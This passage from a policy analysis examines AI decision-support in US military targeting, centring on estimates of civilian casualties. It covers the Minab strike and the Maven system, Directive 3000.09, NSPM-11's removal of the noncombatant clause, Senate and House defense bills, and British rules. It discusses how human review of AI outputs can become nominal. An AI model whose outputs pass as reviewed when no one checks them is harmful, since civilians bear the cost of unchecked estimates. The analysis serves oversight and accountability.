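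Ordinary accuracy tests would probably not have prevented the strike either. A model can recognize vehicles and buildings very well and still pass along a false label from a database. A more useful test would have checked whether Maven could do what its users believed it could. Testers could have given it 50 old records of barracks that had since become schools or clinics, along with recent images, and counted its warnings. If it gave none, staff would have learned that Maven was not performing the check they relied on.

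Palantir has since added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. This suggests such a check was feasible before the war, though no error rates are public. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These checks need testing too, because staff who wrongly assumed that Maven looked for outdated records will now be partly right and may be even less inclined to look for themselves.

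A trained reviewer would probably not have caught the error by rechecking the same file. Semafor notes that reviewers with only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. A recent satellite image or a web search would have been far more useful. Under the Pentagon's 2009 procedure, analysts were already supposed to search for unlisted protected sites in images no more than 180 days old. If that age limit had also applied to images of the target itself, it would have excluded any taken before the fence went up.

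The warnings that CNN's sources described suggest a different problem. If the sources are right, commanders went ahead even though some people had doubts. More training for analysts would not have fixed that, because someone with doubts needed the power to take the site off the list until a colleague had looked at a current image. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm, by then down to one person, never reviewed the site.

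Minab thus supports both conditions, but only if they are strict. The tests would have to cover the data and what users expect of the tool, and commanders would have to be unable to dismiss a reviewer's doubts.

### The cost of waiting

Unlike a fixed building, some targets cannot wait a day, and critics of strict rules argue that delay also kills people. David Deptula, the retired general who doubts that these tools suit a war with China, led the early air campaign in Afghanistan. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that every bomb needed approval from the four-star general in charge of Central Command, and that restrictive rules once led American forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" Deptula asked. Planners told him that in 2015, approval for some targets in Syria could take more than 45 days.

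Nobody can answer his question, since the war might have gone on under another leader. Those delays came from rules about who had to approve a strike and how much civilian harm was acceptable. Some targets in Syria required complete certainty that there would be no collateral damage. The noncombatant clause set neither kind of rule. Most of the testing takes place before a campaign, so any delay to a strike would mainly be the time an analyst needs to check the estimate.

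Whether that time is worth spending depends on the target. Let *r* be the chance that a check reveals a mistake that would kill *C* civilians. Let *q* be the chance that the delay allows an attack that kills *D* people. The check saves lives on average if

*rC* > *qD*.

For a building like the school in Minab, *q* is close to zero, so almost any check is worthwhile. The Kabul strike is a much closer call. If a second bomb could have killed as many people as the first, about 183, and a ten-minute check had carried a 1 percent chance of letting it through, the check would have been worthwhile only if it had a better than 18 percent chance of revealing the mistake. But the strike team had followed the car for eight hours, and an independent reviewer could have worked during that time without delaying the strike.

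Waiting can sometimes serve both aims. Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, described flying over an Army convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 when it came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules would have let him bomb the buildings, but he held back because civilians were nearby. Fifteen minutes later, a gunship arrived and took out the firing positions. He had time to wait because the enemy's fire was doing little damage. He might have chosen differently if soldiers had been dying below him, and the conditions should allow for that.

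### Whether AI reduces misidentification

Another objection is that the conditions slow down tools that could prevent strikes like these. CNA's research on the causes of civilian harm gives this some support. Larry Lewis, who founded CNA's center for autonomy and AI, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Software that searched for evidence against an assumption could help.

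Estimates of how much harm comes from misidentification depend on who investigates. In 2021 the journalist Azmat Khan reported in The New York Times that the Pentagon's own reviews of air strikes against the Islamic State found misidentification in only 4 percent of cases. At the sites she visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. If her figures are closer to the truth, better identification could save many lives, but most incidents would still have other causes.

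Better equipment does not automatically reduce harm. Drones can watch a target for much longer than jets can, but in 2013 Lewis and Sarah Holewinski reported that, per engagement, drone strikes over one year of the Afghan war had been about ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. Holewinski said jet pilots had lowered their casualty rate because they had received clear directives and training on protecting civilians.

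AI can also find people whom nobody would otherwise have attacked. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected the survivor's claim. If his account is true, people misidentified the occupants of a vehicle that the model had correctly detected.

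Lewis similarly warns that AI that simply copies current military tasks can make the same errors faster, and says that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm. The objection is a good reason not to ban these tools but a weak reason to drop the conditions, because the noncombatant clause allowed any tool that met them, and only a test can show whether a tool reduces misidentification or speeds it up.

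### What the casualty figures show

Supporters often claim that AI protects civilians by making strikes more precise. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and the Intercept that Maven's technology was "critical" to protecting civilians in war. Shoker and Dorsey consider the public evidence poor that AI systematically reduces civilian casualties. The best before-and-after figures come from Somalia, where Airwars had been tracking alleged American strikes since 2007 and Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017.

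| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than the earlier 64 strikes killed. The higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The change in the last row could easily be chance, because it rests on small numbers, roughly nine strikes out of 64 and a little over 30 out of 153.

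Even a real increase might have nothing to do with AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Both changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike without AI. The Intercept acknowledges this in its investigation and adds that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures do not support the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, but they do not show that it made them deadlier either.

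The counts are also disputed. In early 2020, U.S. Africa Command maintained that hundreds of air strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, according to The Intercept (2020). Anyone using the official figures would have found almost no harm to measure either before or after Maven.

Official and independent counts can be close when both sides investigate the same incident. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon accepted 80 deaths from a U.S. strike on a Yemeni port in April 2025, where Airwars had counted at least 84. Across the seven-week campaign, the Pentagon accepted 153 deaths in three incidents, while Airwars counted at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from incidents the Pentagon did not accept.

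Only a few strikes have a publicly confirmed link to AI. After American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars describes this as the first such statement about individual strikes. Up to three civilians reportedly died, and the Pentagon has admitted one civilian casualty. A handful of strikes with a low toll is too little evidence to establish a rate of civilian harm. The much larger Iranian campaign doesn't establish one either, because both American and Israeli forces were bombing when the nearly 1,700 civilian deaths that Airwars counted there occurred.

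Even with better records, an increase in strikes could outweigh a lower death rate per strike. In Somalia, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 percent to keep total deaths at 25. More strikes might save lives by ending a war sooner, but the Iran war was still going on in late November, nine months after its record-breaking first day.

To isolate the software's effect, researchers would need to know which strikes used it. They could then compare similar strikes with and without it, in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon could do this now with classified records, if it has investigated the outcomes of those strikes.

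### Accountability after the fact

The record gives little reason for confidence that commanders answer for unlawful strikes, though some officers would say they already do and that no special rule is needed. After the Kabul strike, Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation not to discipline anyone. In an inquiry into a 2018 drone strike in Somalia, the Pentagon acknowledged that a woman and a child had died but found that the forces involved had followed standard procedures (published by the Intercept and described by the Pulitzer Center, 2023). The Pentagon never released its second review of the Barisha attack.

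An honest and reasonable mistake often leaves nobody to punish, so these outcomes are not necessarily cover-ups. But if forces can follow every procedure and still kill a family, the procedures need to change, and punishment after the fact is poorly suited to changing them. A condition that applies before the tool is used can suit that purpose better, because it would require someone to find out what Maven fails to check before staff rely on it.

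The objection does expose a weakness in the clause. Only the Pentagon can enforce it, and the Pentagon has been slow to publish its investigations. The clause already existed when the missiles hit Minab, and no public account shows whether anyone asked if it applied.

### Review in name only

The opposite objection is that the conditions are too weak. Shoker and Dorsey write that the AI systems on today's battlefields "only nominally preserve human control". If so, a rule that permits AI estimates whenever a trained person signs them may do harm, because it officially approves a check that nobody carries out. Critics who hold this view would rather forbid the estimates.

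They are right about commands that treat a signature as enough, but a signature alone does not meet the clause's standard of judgment and care. If the workload leaves reviewers no time for either, the clause, properly read, forbids the estimate. However, the agency decides whether its own reviewers are exercising care, and it has a strong incentive to say they are.

A ban would avoid that difficulty, but people would then do the work without AI, as they did in Kabul, where they watched a car for eight hours and still misjudged it. It would also rule out a detector that only warned when a child walked into view. A better remedy is to make the oversight condition measurable. Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that their systems can operate within the law. For casualty estimates, part of that proof could come from exercises in which reviewers check estimates containing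 planted errors at wartime speed. If they catch hardly any of the errors, their command should treat the estimates as unreviewed and stop using them until it has more reviewers or fewer targets.

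## How American policy has applied and changed the requirement

Directive 3000.09 is the American policy that comes closest to requiring proof that human review works. Before the Pentagon fields most autonomous weapons, senior officials must confirm that the operators' training, controls and procedures let them use the weapon with judgment. But the directive covers only weapons, which excludes most software that counts people or labels buildings. The noncombatant clause covered some of that software until June 2026. AI casualty estimates now fall under the law of war, general AI policy and a civilian harm program that has lost many of its staff.

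### What Directive 3000.09 requires of weapons

The Department of Defense issued *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2012 and replaced it with the current version in January 2023. The directive sets conditions for how the armed forces design, test, approve and use weapons with autonomous functions. Michael Horowitz, whose office oversaw the revision, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon.

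Developers have to test these weapons in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The tests must give enough confidence that a weapon will complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the attack or get more input from the operator. Developers also have to show that they can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. After the first operational tests, they must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. The directive therefore allows overnight retraining like that of Maven's models in 2022, but a weapon's developers would have to retest the result.

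The armed services must certify that operators are trained in what a weapon can do and in the law and rules that govern its use. They must also review that training periodically so that operators understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions. The controls must show the weapon's status and let a trained operator switch functions on and off.

Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews, with the under secretary for research joining the first and the under secretary for acquisition the second. At the first review, they verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second, they verify that someone is monitoring changes in the "operational environment,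 data inputs, and use" that could cause failures. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, targets or environment can require both approvals again.

Weapons exempt from this senior review include semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against incoming weapons. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive's separate requirements for testing and training still apply despite these exceptions.

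Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the reviews are. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### Why the directive largely misses decision support

The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" and unarmed platforms, such as a drone that carries only cameras. Both exclusions therefore apply when an analyst uses Maven to look for people in video from such a drone.

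The boundary is less clear for software closer to the weapon. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that automatically identify potential targets, point them out to an operator or rank them, and Maven performs similar functions. Whether the directive covers such software depends on whether the software is part of a weapon system, a term the directive leaves to the Pentagon's dictionary. The directive probably applies if a detection model runs on an armed drone's targeting console, but the argument for applying it is much weaker if the same model runs at a headquarters that passes the findings to whichever unit has a missile in range.

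Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. However, a better definition of autonomy would bring little casualty-estimation software under the directive, because most of it is excluded for not being a weapon.

The directive also differs in its main purpose, which is to reduce "unintended engagements", where a weapon attacks something its commander or operator did not intend to attack, or causes unacceptable collateral damage. At Minab, the missiles apparently hit the site that staff had put on the target list, so the weapons may have worked as intended. The error was in the information people had used to choose the target. The directive's requirement to monitor data inputs would have been useful there, but it applies to autonomous weapons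 under senior review, not to a targeting database.

The Pentagon's AI principles of February 2020, which the directive reprints, fill part of this gap. They call for personnel to exercise judgment and care, and for AI systems to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested and assured within those uses "across their entire life cycles". The directive applies the principles to weapons, but their wording covers all of the Pentagon's AI.

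The noncombatant clause set almost the same two conditions four years later. It applied them to casualty estimates and forbade the use of AI when they were not met. The principles do not require a commander to stop using an untested tool, so they are much easier to overlook during a campaign.

### The civilian harm policy and its staff

The Pentagon's civilian harm policy applies whether or not a strike involves AI. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin set it out in an action plan in 2022, and the Pentagon turned it into a standing instruction in December 2023. The plan and the instruction created staff and procedures to help commanders understand where civilians are, reduce the risk to them, investigate harm and learn from it. These staff are well suited to review an AI casualty estimate because they are supposed to look for civilians the targeting staff may have missed.

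The instruction still seems to be in force. The Department of War's *DTM-26-001* (2026), an internal policy memorandum dated four days after NSPM-11, lists it among its references. Just Security found in July that the legal and policy frameworks remained intact on paper, but that the resources for them had "drastically diminished" since early 2025.

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which built the civilian environment layer for Maven, shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025. Central Command's civilian harm team had one member left when the Iran war began. The Pentagon weakened the review of civilian harm but did not repeal the instruction that calls for it.

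Rebuilding the staff would probably improve casualty estimates faster than writing a new rule, but the military would still need test results to know how often a particular model misses people.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 focused on removing limits. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to adopt a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Liang, the order implied a reassessment of the department's earlier restraints. Anthropic refused such terms, which led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

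The order limited what vendors could forbid, but it did not by itself cancel the government's own rules. Vendors could no longer expect to use contracts to keep their models out of casualty estimation, but the noncombatant clause still required testing and oversight for that use. Government policy therefore became more important, as the main remaining limit apart from the law.

By itself, the law requires only feasible precautions. These probably include some check that software is reliable, but the law sets no maximum error rate and does not assign the testing to anyone. A staff lawyer could reasonably conclude that it is lawful to use a language model to summarize reports about civilians, even if nobody has measured how often the model leaves out a family.

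### What NSPM-11 put in place

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, and the White House organized it around four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies are to remove "unnecessary barriers" and make the most advanced models broadly available without delay. Under adaptation, they are to use commercial and open-source technology from a range of suppliers and make sure it suits its intended use. Assurance and accountability are the pillars closest to the subjects of the noncombatant clause.

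The assurance pillar covers all AI that national security agencies adopt. It requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and calls for rigorous testing. Robust systems maintain their performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This requirement is broader than the clause, which required testing only within a system's well-defined uses. For example, a model built to count people on farmland would also have to work to some standard in a city.

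But the memorandum does not specify that standard. Its testing is supposed to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. Most of these concern whether a system is secure, running and compatible with others, and a system that counts people could be all three and still miss everyone under a roof. Reliability is defined as performing "as required", so it covers missed civilians only if someone first writes an acceptable miss rate into the requirements.

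The accountability pillar is narrower than its name suggests. It forbids the use of AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and it protects the civil liberties and privacy of Americans. Under it, commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met". "These obligations" most naturally means the ones just listed, and none of them concerns civilians in a foreign war zone. The passage therefore adds little to commanders' existing accountability for strikes under military law.

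The White House mentions civilians abroad only in the memorandum's opening, where it expects AI to "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". This expectation is a reason to adopt AI and places no condition on its use.

NSPM-11 also gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI and develop a curriculum on its capabilities and limits. A separate plan for computing facilities, due by the same date, was to include an AI test range. These could all help with casualty estimates. A shared test range, for example, could use simulated civilians in scenes that no single program would pay to stage. The curriculum is a less promising safeguard, because analysts need training on their own tool more than a general introduction to AI.

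### What the change removed

The rescission took effect immediately, but the White House allowed 90 days for a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, so the government did not have to replace the noncombatant clause for up to three months.

The White House removed the clause that applied requirements for testing, training and command responsibility specifically to noncombatants and made them a condition of use, though general versions of those requirements remained. Under the clause, policy forbade the use of software that had not been tested for estimating civilian harm or had no one responsible for the result. NSPM-11 instructs national security agencies to test their AI, but it does not bar a commander from using an untested tool to count civilians.

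Assuming that the "associated guidance" NSPM-11 rescinded included the 2024 Framework, the minimum practices for high-impact AI are also no longer required. These included risk assessments, independent review and measures against automation bias. Agencies can still follow them voluntarily, and some offices probably do, but a program manager under pressure to field a model quickly now has one less argument for taking the time to do so.

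The loss may be smaller than it appears from the public documents. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, which could contain rules on targeting. A secret rule can bind a targeting staff, but companies, most allies and the public could not check whether it existed or whether anyone followed it. It is also unclear how much the clause achieved while it was in force. No public account describes a tool that it stopped, and it did not prevent the strike on the school in Minab.

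### The administration's reasons and its critics

The administration's case was mainly about speed and supply. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* called the 2024 memorandum outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". NSPM-11 itself added that "undue bureaucracy" had slowed adoption while competitors used AI with little regard for human oversight.

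The dispute with Anthropic showed that dependence on one vendor was a real problem, but that problem had nothing to do with the noncombatant clause, which applied equally to every supplier. The complaint about bureaucracy is more relevant because testing and documentation take time, but neither document mentions the clause or gives an example of a tool it delayed. The point about competitors is a good reason to field useful software quickly, but not to drop a check on casualty estimates, because American forces gain no advantage over China when they mistake an occupied building for an empty one.

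In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco welcomed the memorandum's call for updated military AI policies and more technical staff. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. Freedberg's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) reported a sweeping revision of the earlier guardrails on military AI.

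EPIC was harsher, accusing the administration of removing guardrails and paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. This criticism concerns the rights of people in the United States, so it does not directly address the loss of the noncombatant clause. Even the critics paid more attention to surveillance than to estimating civilian deaths from strikes.

Contracts could restore some of what the White House removed. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the government to turn the four pillars into contract requirements. If the Pentagon did this for casualty estimation, it could require a vendor to show that its product misses no more than a stated share of people indoors, under trees and at night. That would make "reliability" measurable, though a contract would cover only the vendor's product, not the analyst's workload.

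### The guidance due in September

NSPM-11 set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for a revised Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as central to an argument in Washington over whether the government has adequate guardrails for using AI in bombing. Crowell & Moring thought the revision might radically change the American approach.

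The White House gave few details about what the revision should contain. It asked for "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, consistency with the four pillars, and an annual review. The Pentagon could meet those instructions by loosening the approval process or extending the directive to decision support. Either change would affect civilians more than another attempt to define autonomy.

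The new governance policy, due on the same day, may matter more for casualty estimates because it is supposed to cover national security systems generally. The White House assigned it to the Office of Management and Budget and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for such systems. The policy must include implementation and reporting requirements and follow the rules for civilian government AI as far as appropriate. Those rules set minimum practices for high-impact AI, so the new policy could bring back something like the 2024 practices. It is unclear whether officials have issued the policy or how much of it they would publish.

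### Six bills in the Senate

Executive policy changed twice in less than two years, which is a strong argument for putting the requirement in statute. Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and Just Security compares them in detail.

| Sponsors | Testing | Operator training | Human authority | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Rigorous, over the whole lifecycle | Some understanding of the system | AI sorted by the human judgment needed to limit risks to life | Monitoring and reporting after fielding |
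| Schiff | In realistic settings with civilians present, including how people and machines work together | In realistic settings; operators must assess whether outputs comply with the law | A designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements | Repositories of incidents and system failures |
| Slotkin | Error rate no higher than trained humans', as a condition for a waiver | No general requirement | Ban on autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgment | No general requirement |
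| Gillibrand | Rigorous, over the whole lifecycle | Some understanding of the system | Extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs | Documentation and audits for high-consequence uses |
| Kelly | Features that help people understand and oversee the system | In realistic settings and in working with machines | "Ultimate human responsibility" for commanders or operators | Retention of targeting records |
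| Kelly and Cotton | Study of AI's effects on human performance | Study of skill retention | No new limit | No general requirement |

The testing rule in Senator Adam Schiff's bill is the best suited to casualty estimates, because a test with realistic civilian presence would measure how many civilians the system and its operators miss. The bill also requires testing however the Pentagon acquires a system, so buying commercial software quickly would not exempt it. But the bill governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and much planning software could fall outside it for the same reason that such software falls outside Directive 3000.09.

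Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill covers military AI more broadly. It would require extra review by a person when an output is uncertain or anomalous, which would help when a model gives a building a 55 percent chance of being a school. If everyone is indoors and the software reports with high confidence that no one is present, the requirement would not apply unless areas the sensors cannot see counted as uncertain.

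Senator Mark Kelly's requirement to keep targeting records would make it easier to reconstruct how a bad estimate was made. The bill he introduced with Senator Tom Cotton addresses the possible gradual loss of skills among people who rely on AI. It would have the Pentagon determine which roles are most affected and when AI improves or degrades human performance. The results could show how many estimates an analyst can properly check in a shift, but the bill would not limit that number.

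Senator Elissa Slotkin's standard of human error rates applies only to waivers of one prohibition in her bill. The bill mainly prohibits AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, certain domestic surveillance, and autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The Secretary of Defense could waive the last prohibition in extraordinary circumstances, and one of the conditions is a comparison of the system's error rates with those of trained operators. The standard would not have applied to an ordinary decision-support tool with a person approving each strike.

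Other bills have exceptions. A bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed would exempt some continuously supervised weapons from certain reviews if the secretary found them "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives and Congress did not object. Gillibrand's bill would let the Pentagon delay notifying Congress about some high-consequence AI when immediate disclosure could endanger national security.

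None of the six bills systematically requires an assessment of how an AI system could harm civilians before forces use it. Just Security also points out that they do not specify how much time or information an operator needs, or how training should address automation bias. Most of the monitoring rules concern technical failures, so a tool that was working normally could produce an output that led to civilian deaths without triggering a report. The senators were writing about autonomous weapons and human control in general, and the noncombatant clause, though vague, was more precise about the estimate of civilian harm.

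### From the committee text to the compromise bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, on 10 June. Liang reports that the AI provisions largely follow the Coons and Reed bill and include substantial parts of Kelly's. The committee also included the Kelly and Cotton study and a ban on using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Republican majority accepted the language into the base text, although most of the sponsors were Democrats.

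The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies, and the bill would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a Senate Armed Services Committee summary. The safeguards were a condition for wider use, much as the noncombatant clause had been.

Section 1647 of the Senate bill would cover autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. Systems would have to let people supervise them and take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would sort systems into two tiers according to how much human judgment they need to limit risks, including harm to noncombatant civilians. It would also have to test them in realistic conditions, train personnel to question and override their outputs, and keep a repository of failures. Liang writes that the repository would include near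 misses, which could reveal a weakness before it kills anyone.

Casualty estimation is part of the military's targeting cycle, so there is a good argument that the section would cover it. But the central definition fits casualty estimation poorly. "Ultimate human responsibility" includes the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". Software that reports zero people in a barn does not use force, so an analyst has no use of force to terminate. The definition also includes understanding the weapon's operational context, which is closer to what she needs. The requirement to train people to question outputs would probably help her more than either part of the definition.

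The Senate text kept Slotkin's three prohibitions but dropped the waiver, which makes the ban on unsupervised lethal force stricter. This also seems to remove her standard of human error rates, which was a condition for the waiver in her bill. The Senate bill has other testing requirements, but Just Security does not describe a numerical or comparative standard among them.

Enforcement would depend heavily on the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, which would have to ensure that systems work as expected in realistic environments. According to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, after staff cuts in 2025. With more systems to check and a third of the money, the office would be unlikely to test each one thoroughly, even if the statute required it.

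A separate provision, section 1653, would require the Secretary of Defense to issue regulations that keep every use of force under an accountable human chain of command. Those regulations would establish who is in charge of a strike, but not who is accountable for the estimate of civilian harm behind it.

The House bill was less demanding but would have covered decision-support systems more clearly. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee contained sections on reporting AI incidents, deploying models rapidly and updating the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Section 1524 of the later House text would have required the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force. That wording plainly covers systems that estimate casualties, as well as software that recommends targets.

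The House version would require the Pentagon's revised policy to address testing, training, human intervention and the ability to trace decisions, but would let the department decide how much of each was enough. For casualty estimates, the best result would combine the House's definition of what the rule covers with the Senate's requirements for records, realistic tests and training to question outputs. Either version alone would make it fairly easy for the Pentagon to exempt an estimation tool or set a low standard for it.

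On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include robust guardrails in the final act.

The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on 8 December. Its titles on procurement and research include sections on the leadership and annual reports of DOT&E, regional test hubs, an alternative pathway for testing, and autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels. None of the section headings in those two titles refers to AI in targeting, but the earlier versions dealt with that subject in much later sections, numbered in the 1500s and 1600s. It is therefore unclear which of the targeting provisions survived, including the House's extension of the directive to decision support.

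Both chambers usually vote on the compromise in December or January, and presidents seldom veto it. If the act contains a rule on decision support, a later president could not withdraw it by memorandum, the way the noncombatant clause was withdrawn. The Pentagon would still write much of the detail, so a weak implementing policy could undo part of what Congress required.

### What binds the Pentagon now

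As of early December 2026, no public rule specifically requires both testing and oversight by trained people before American forces use AI to estimate civilian casualties. Several broader measures apply to such estimates, or may soon.

| Instrument | Does it cover AI casualty estimates? | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Yes | Feasible steps to verify targets and limit civilian harm | In force |
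| AI principles, 2020 | Yes, in general terms | Judgment and care; testing within defined uses | Apparently in force; NSPM-11 does not mention them |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Only if the software is part of a weapon system | Realistic testing, certified operator training, human judgment | Apparently in force; revision overdue |
| Civilian harm instruction, 2023 | Yes, with or without AI | Procedures to understand, reduce and investigate civilian harm | Apparently in force, with far fewer staff |
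| NSPM-11, 2026 | Yes, in general terms | Testing for reliability and robustness; AI training | In force |
| Governance policy under NSPM-11 | Probably | Implementation and reporting rules | Due 3 September; status uncertain |
| Fiscal 2027 defense bill | Depends on the final AI provisions | Possibly testing, training, records and human responsibility | Not yet law on 8 December |

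## What other governments and international bodies require

Many governments have endorsed general rules on testing, training and human judgment for military AI. Few of these rules specifically address estimates of civilian harm, as the American noncombatant clause did. The nearest equivalent is a voluntary declaration that the United States drafted.

### The Political Declaration of 2023

The State Department launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. The noncombatant clause later used the wording of the declaration's measure on testing, one of ten measures. The declaration also specifies, as the clause did not, that states should check that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning after release.

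The training measure, which covers automation bias, applies to people who approve the use of an AI system as well as those who operate it. A commander who accepts an AI harm estimate would arguably need this training, but the clause mentioned only the people responsible for the estimate.

The declaration is weaker on human judgment and on civilians. It calls for "appropriate care" by the people involved and for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses, but it does not forbid uses that lack either. It also says that states should consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians, which a government could do without changing anything.

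The number of states endorsing the declaration rose from 47 in November 2023 (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*) to 54 by March 2024 (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). They include Britain, Australia and Israel, but not China or Russia. The declaration is not legally binding, and nobody checks whether its endorsers follow it. At their first meeting, in March 2024, the endorsers planned three working groups.

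The United States does not appear to have withdrawn its endorsement of the declaration. NSPM-11 rescinded a later memorandum and its associated guidance, which do not include the declaration. But American support for this kind of diplomacy has faded. In December 2025 the United States was one of five countries to vote against a United Nations resolution on military AI that 167 supported (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). It also did not attend the talks that the resolution set up. An ally could still cite the declaration to try to hold the United States to it, but would probably get little response.

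### Britain's principles and named officers

British policy is based on five ethical principles that the Ministry of Defence published in 2022. *The UK's AI Principles*, a page in an online guide for military project teams, lists them as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. They are general, but it is fairly clear how each applies to a casualty estimate.

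Human centricity means assessing a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life, presumably including anyone living near a target. Responsibility means that particular humans answer for the system's results and have a defined way of controlling it. Understanding means that the relevant people can make sense of the outputs, and that designers build the system to allow this. A screen that shows only "0 persons" would be hard to defend under that principle. Bias and harm mitigation also applies when forces move a system to a new setting, such as when they use a model trained on farmland in a city. Reliability must be demonstrable, so a supplier's assurance is not enough.

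The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) turned these principles into mandatory policy. It covers AI across British defence, including software that is not part of a weapon, so it avoids the main gap in Directive 3000.09.

JSP 936 also makes specific people responsible for oversight. Each major organization in the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance with the principles, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Project teams assess a system's ethical risks, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Later guidance follows the system's life cycle because risks and duties change over time and need continuous management, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

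These officers are far removed from individual strikes, so they cannot tell whether a particular estimate is right, and that remains an analyst's job. They can ask whether a tool for counting people has been tested indoors, which nobody seems to have asked in the invented case of the farm store.

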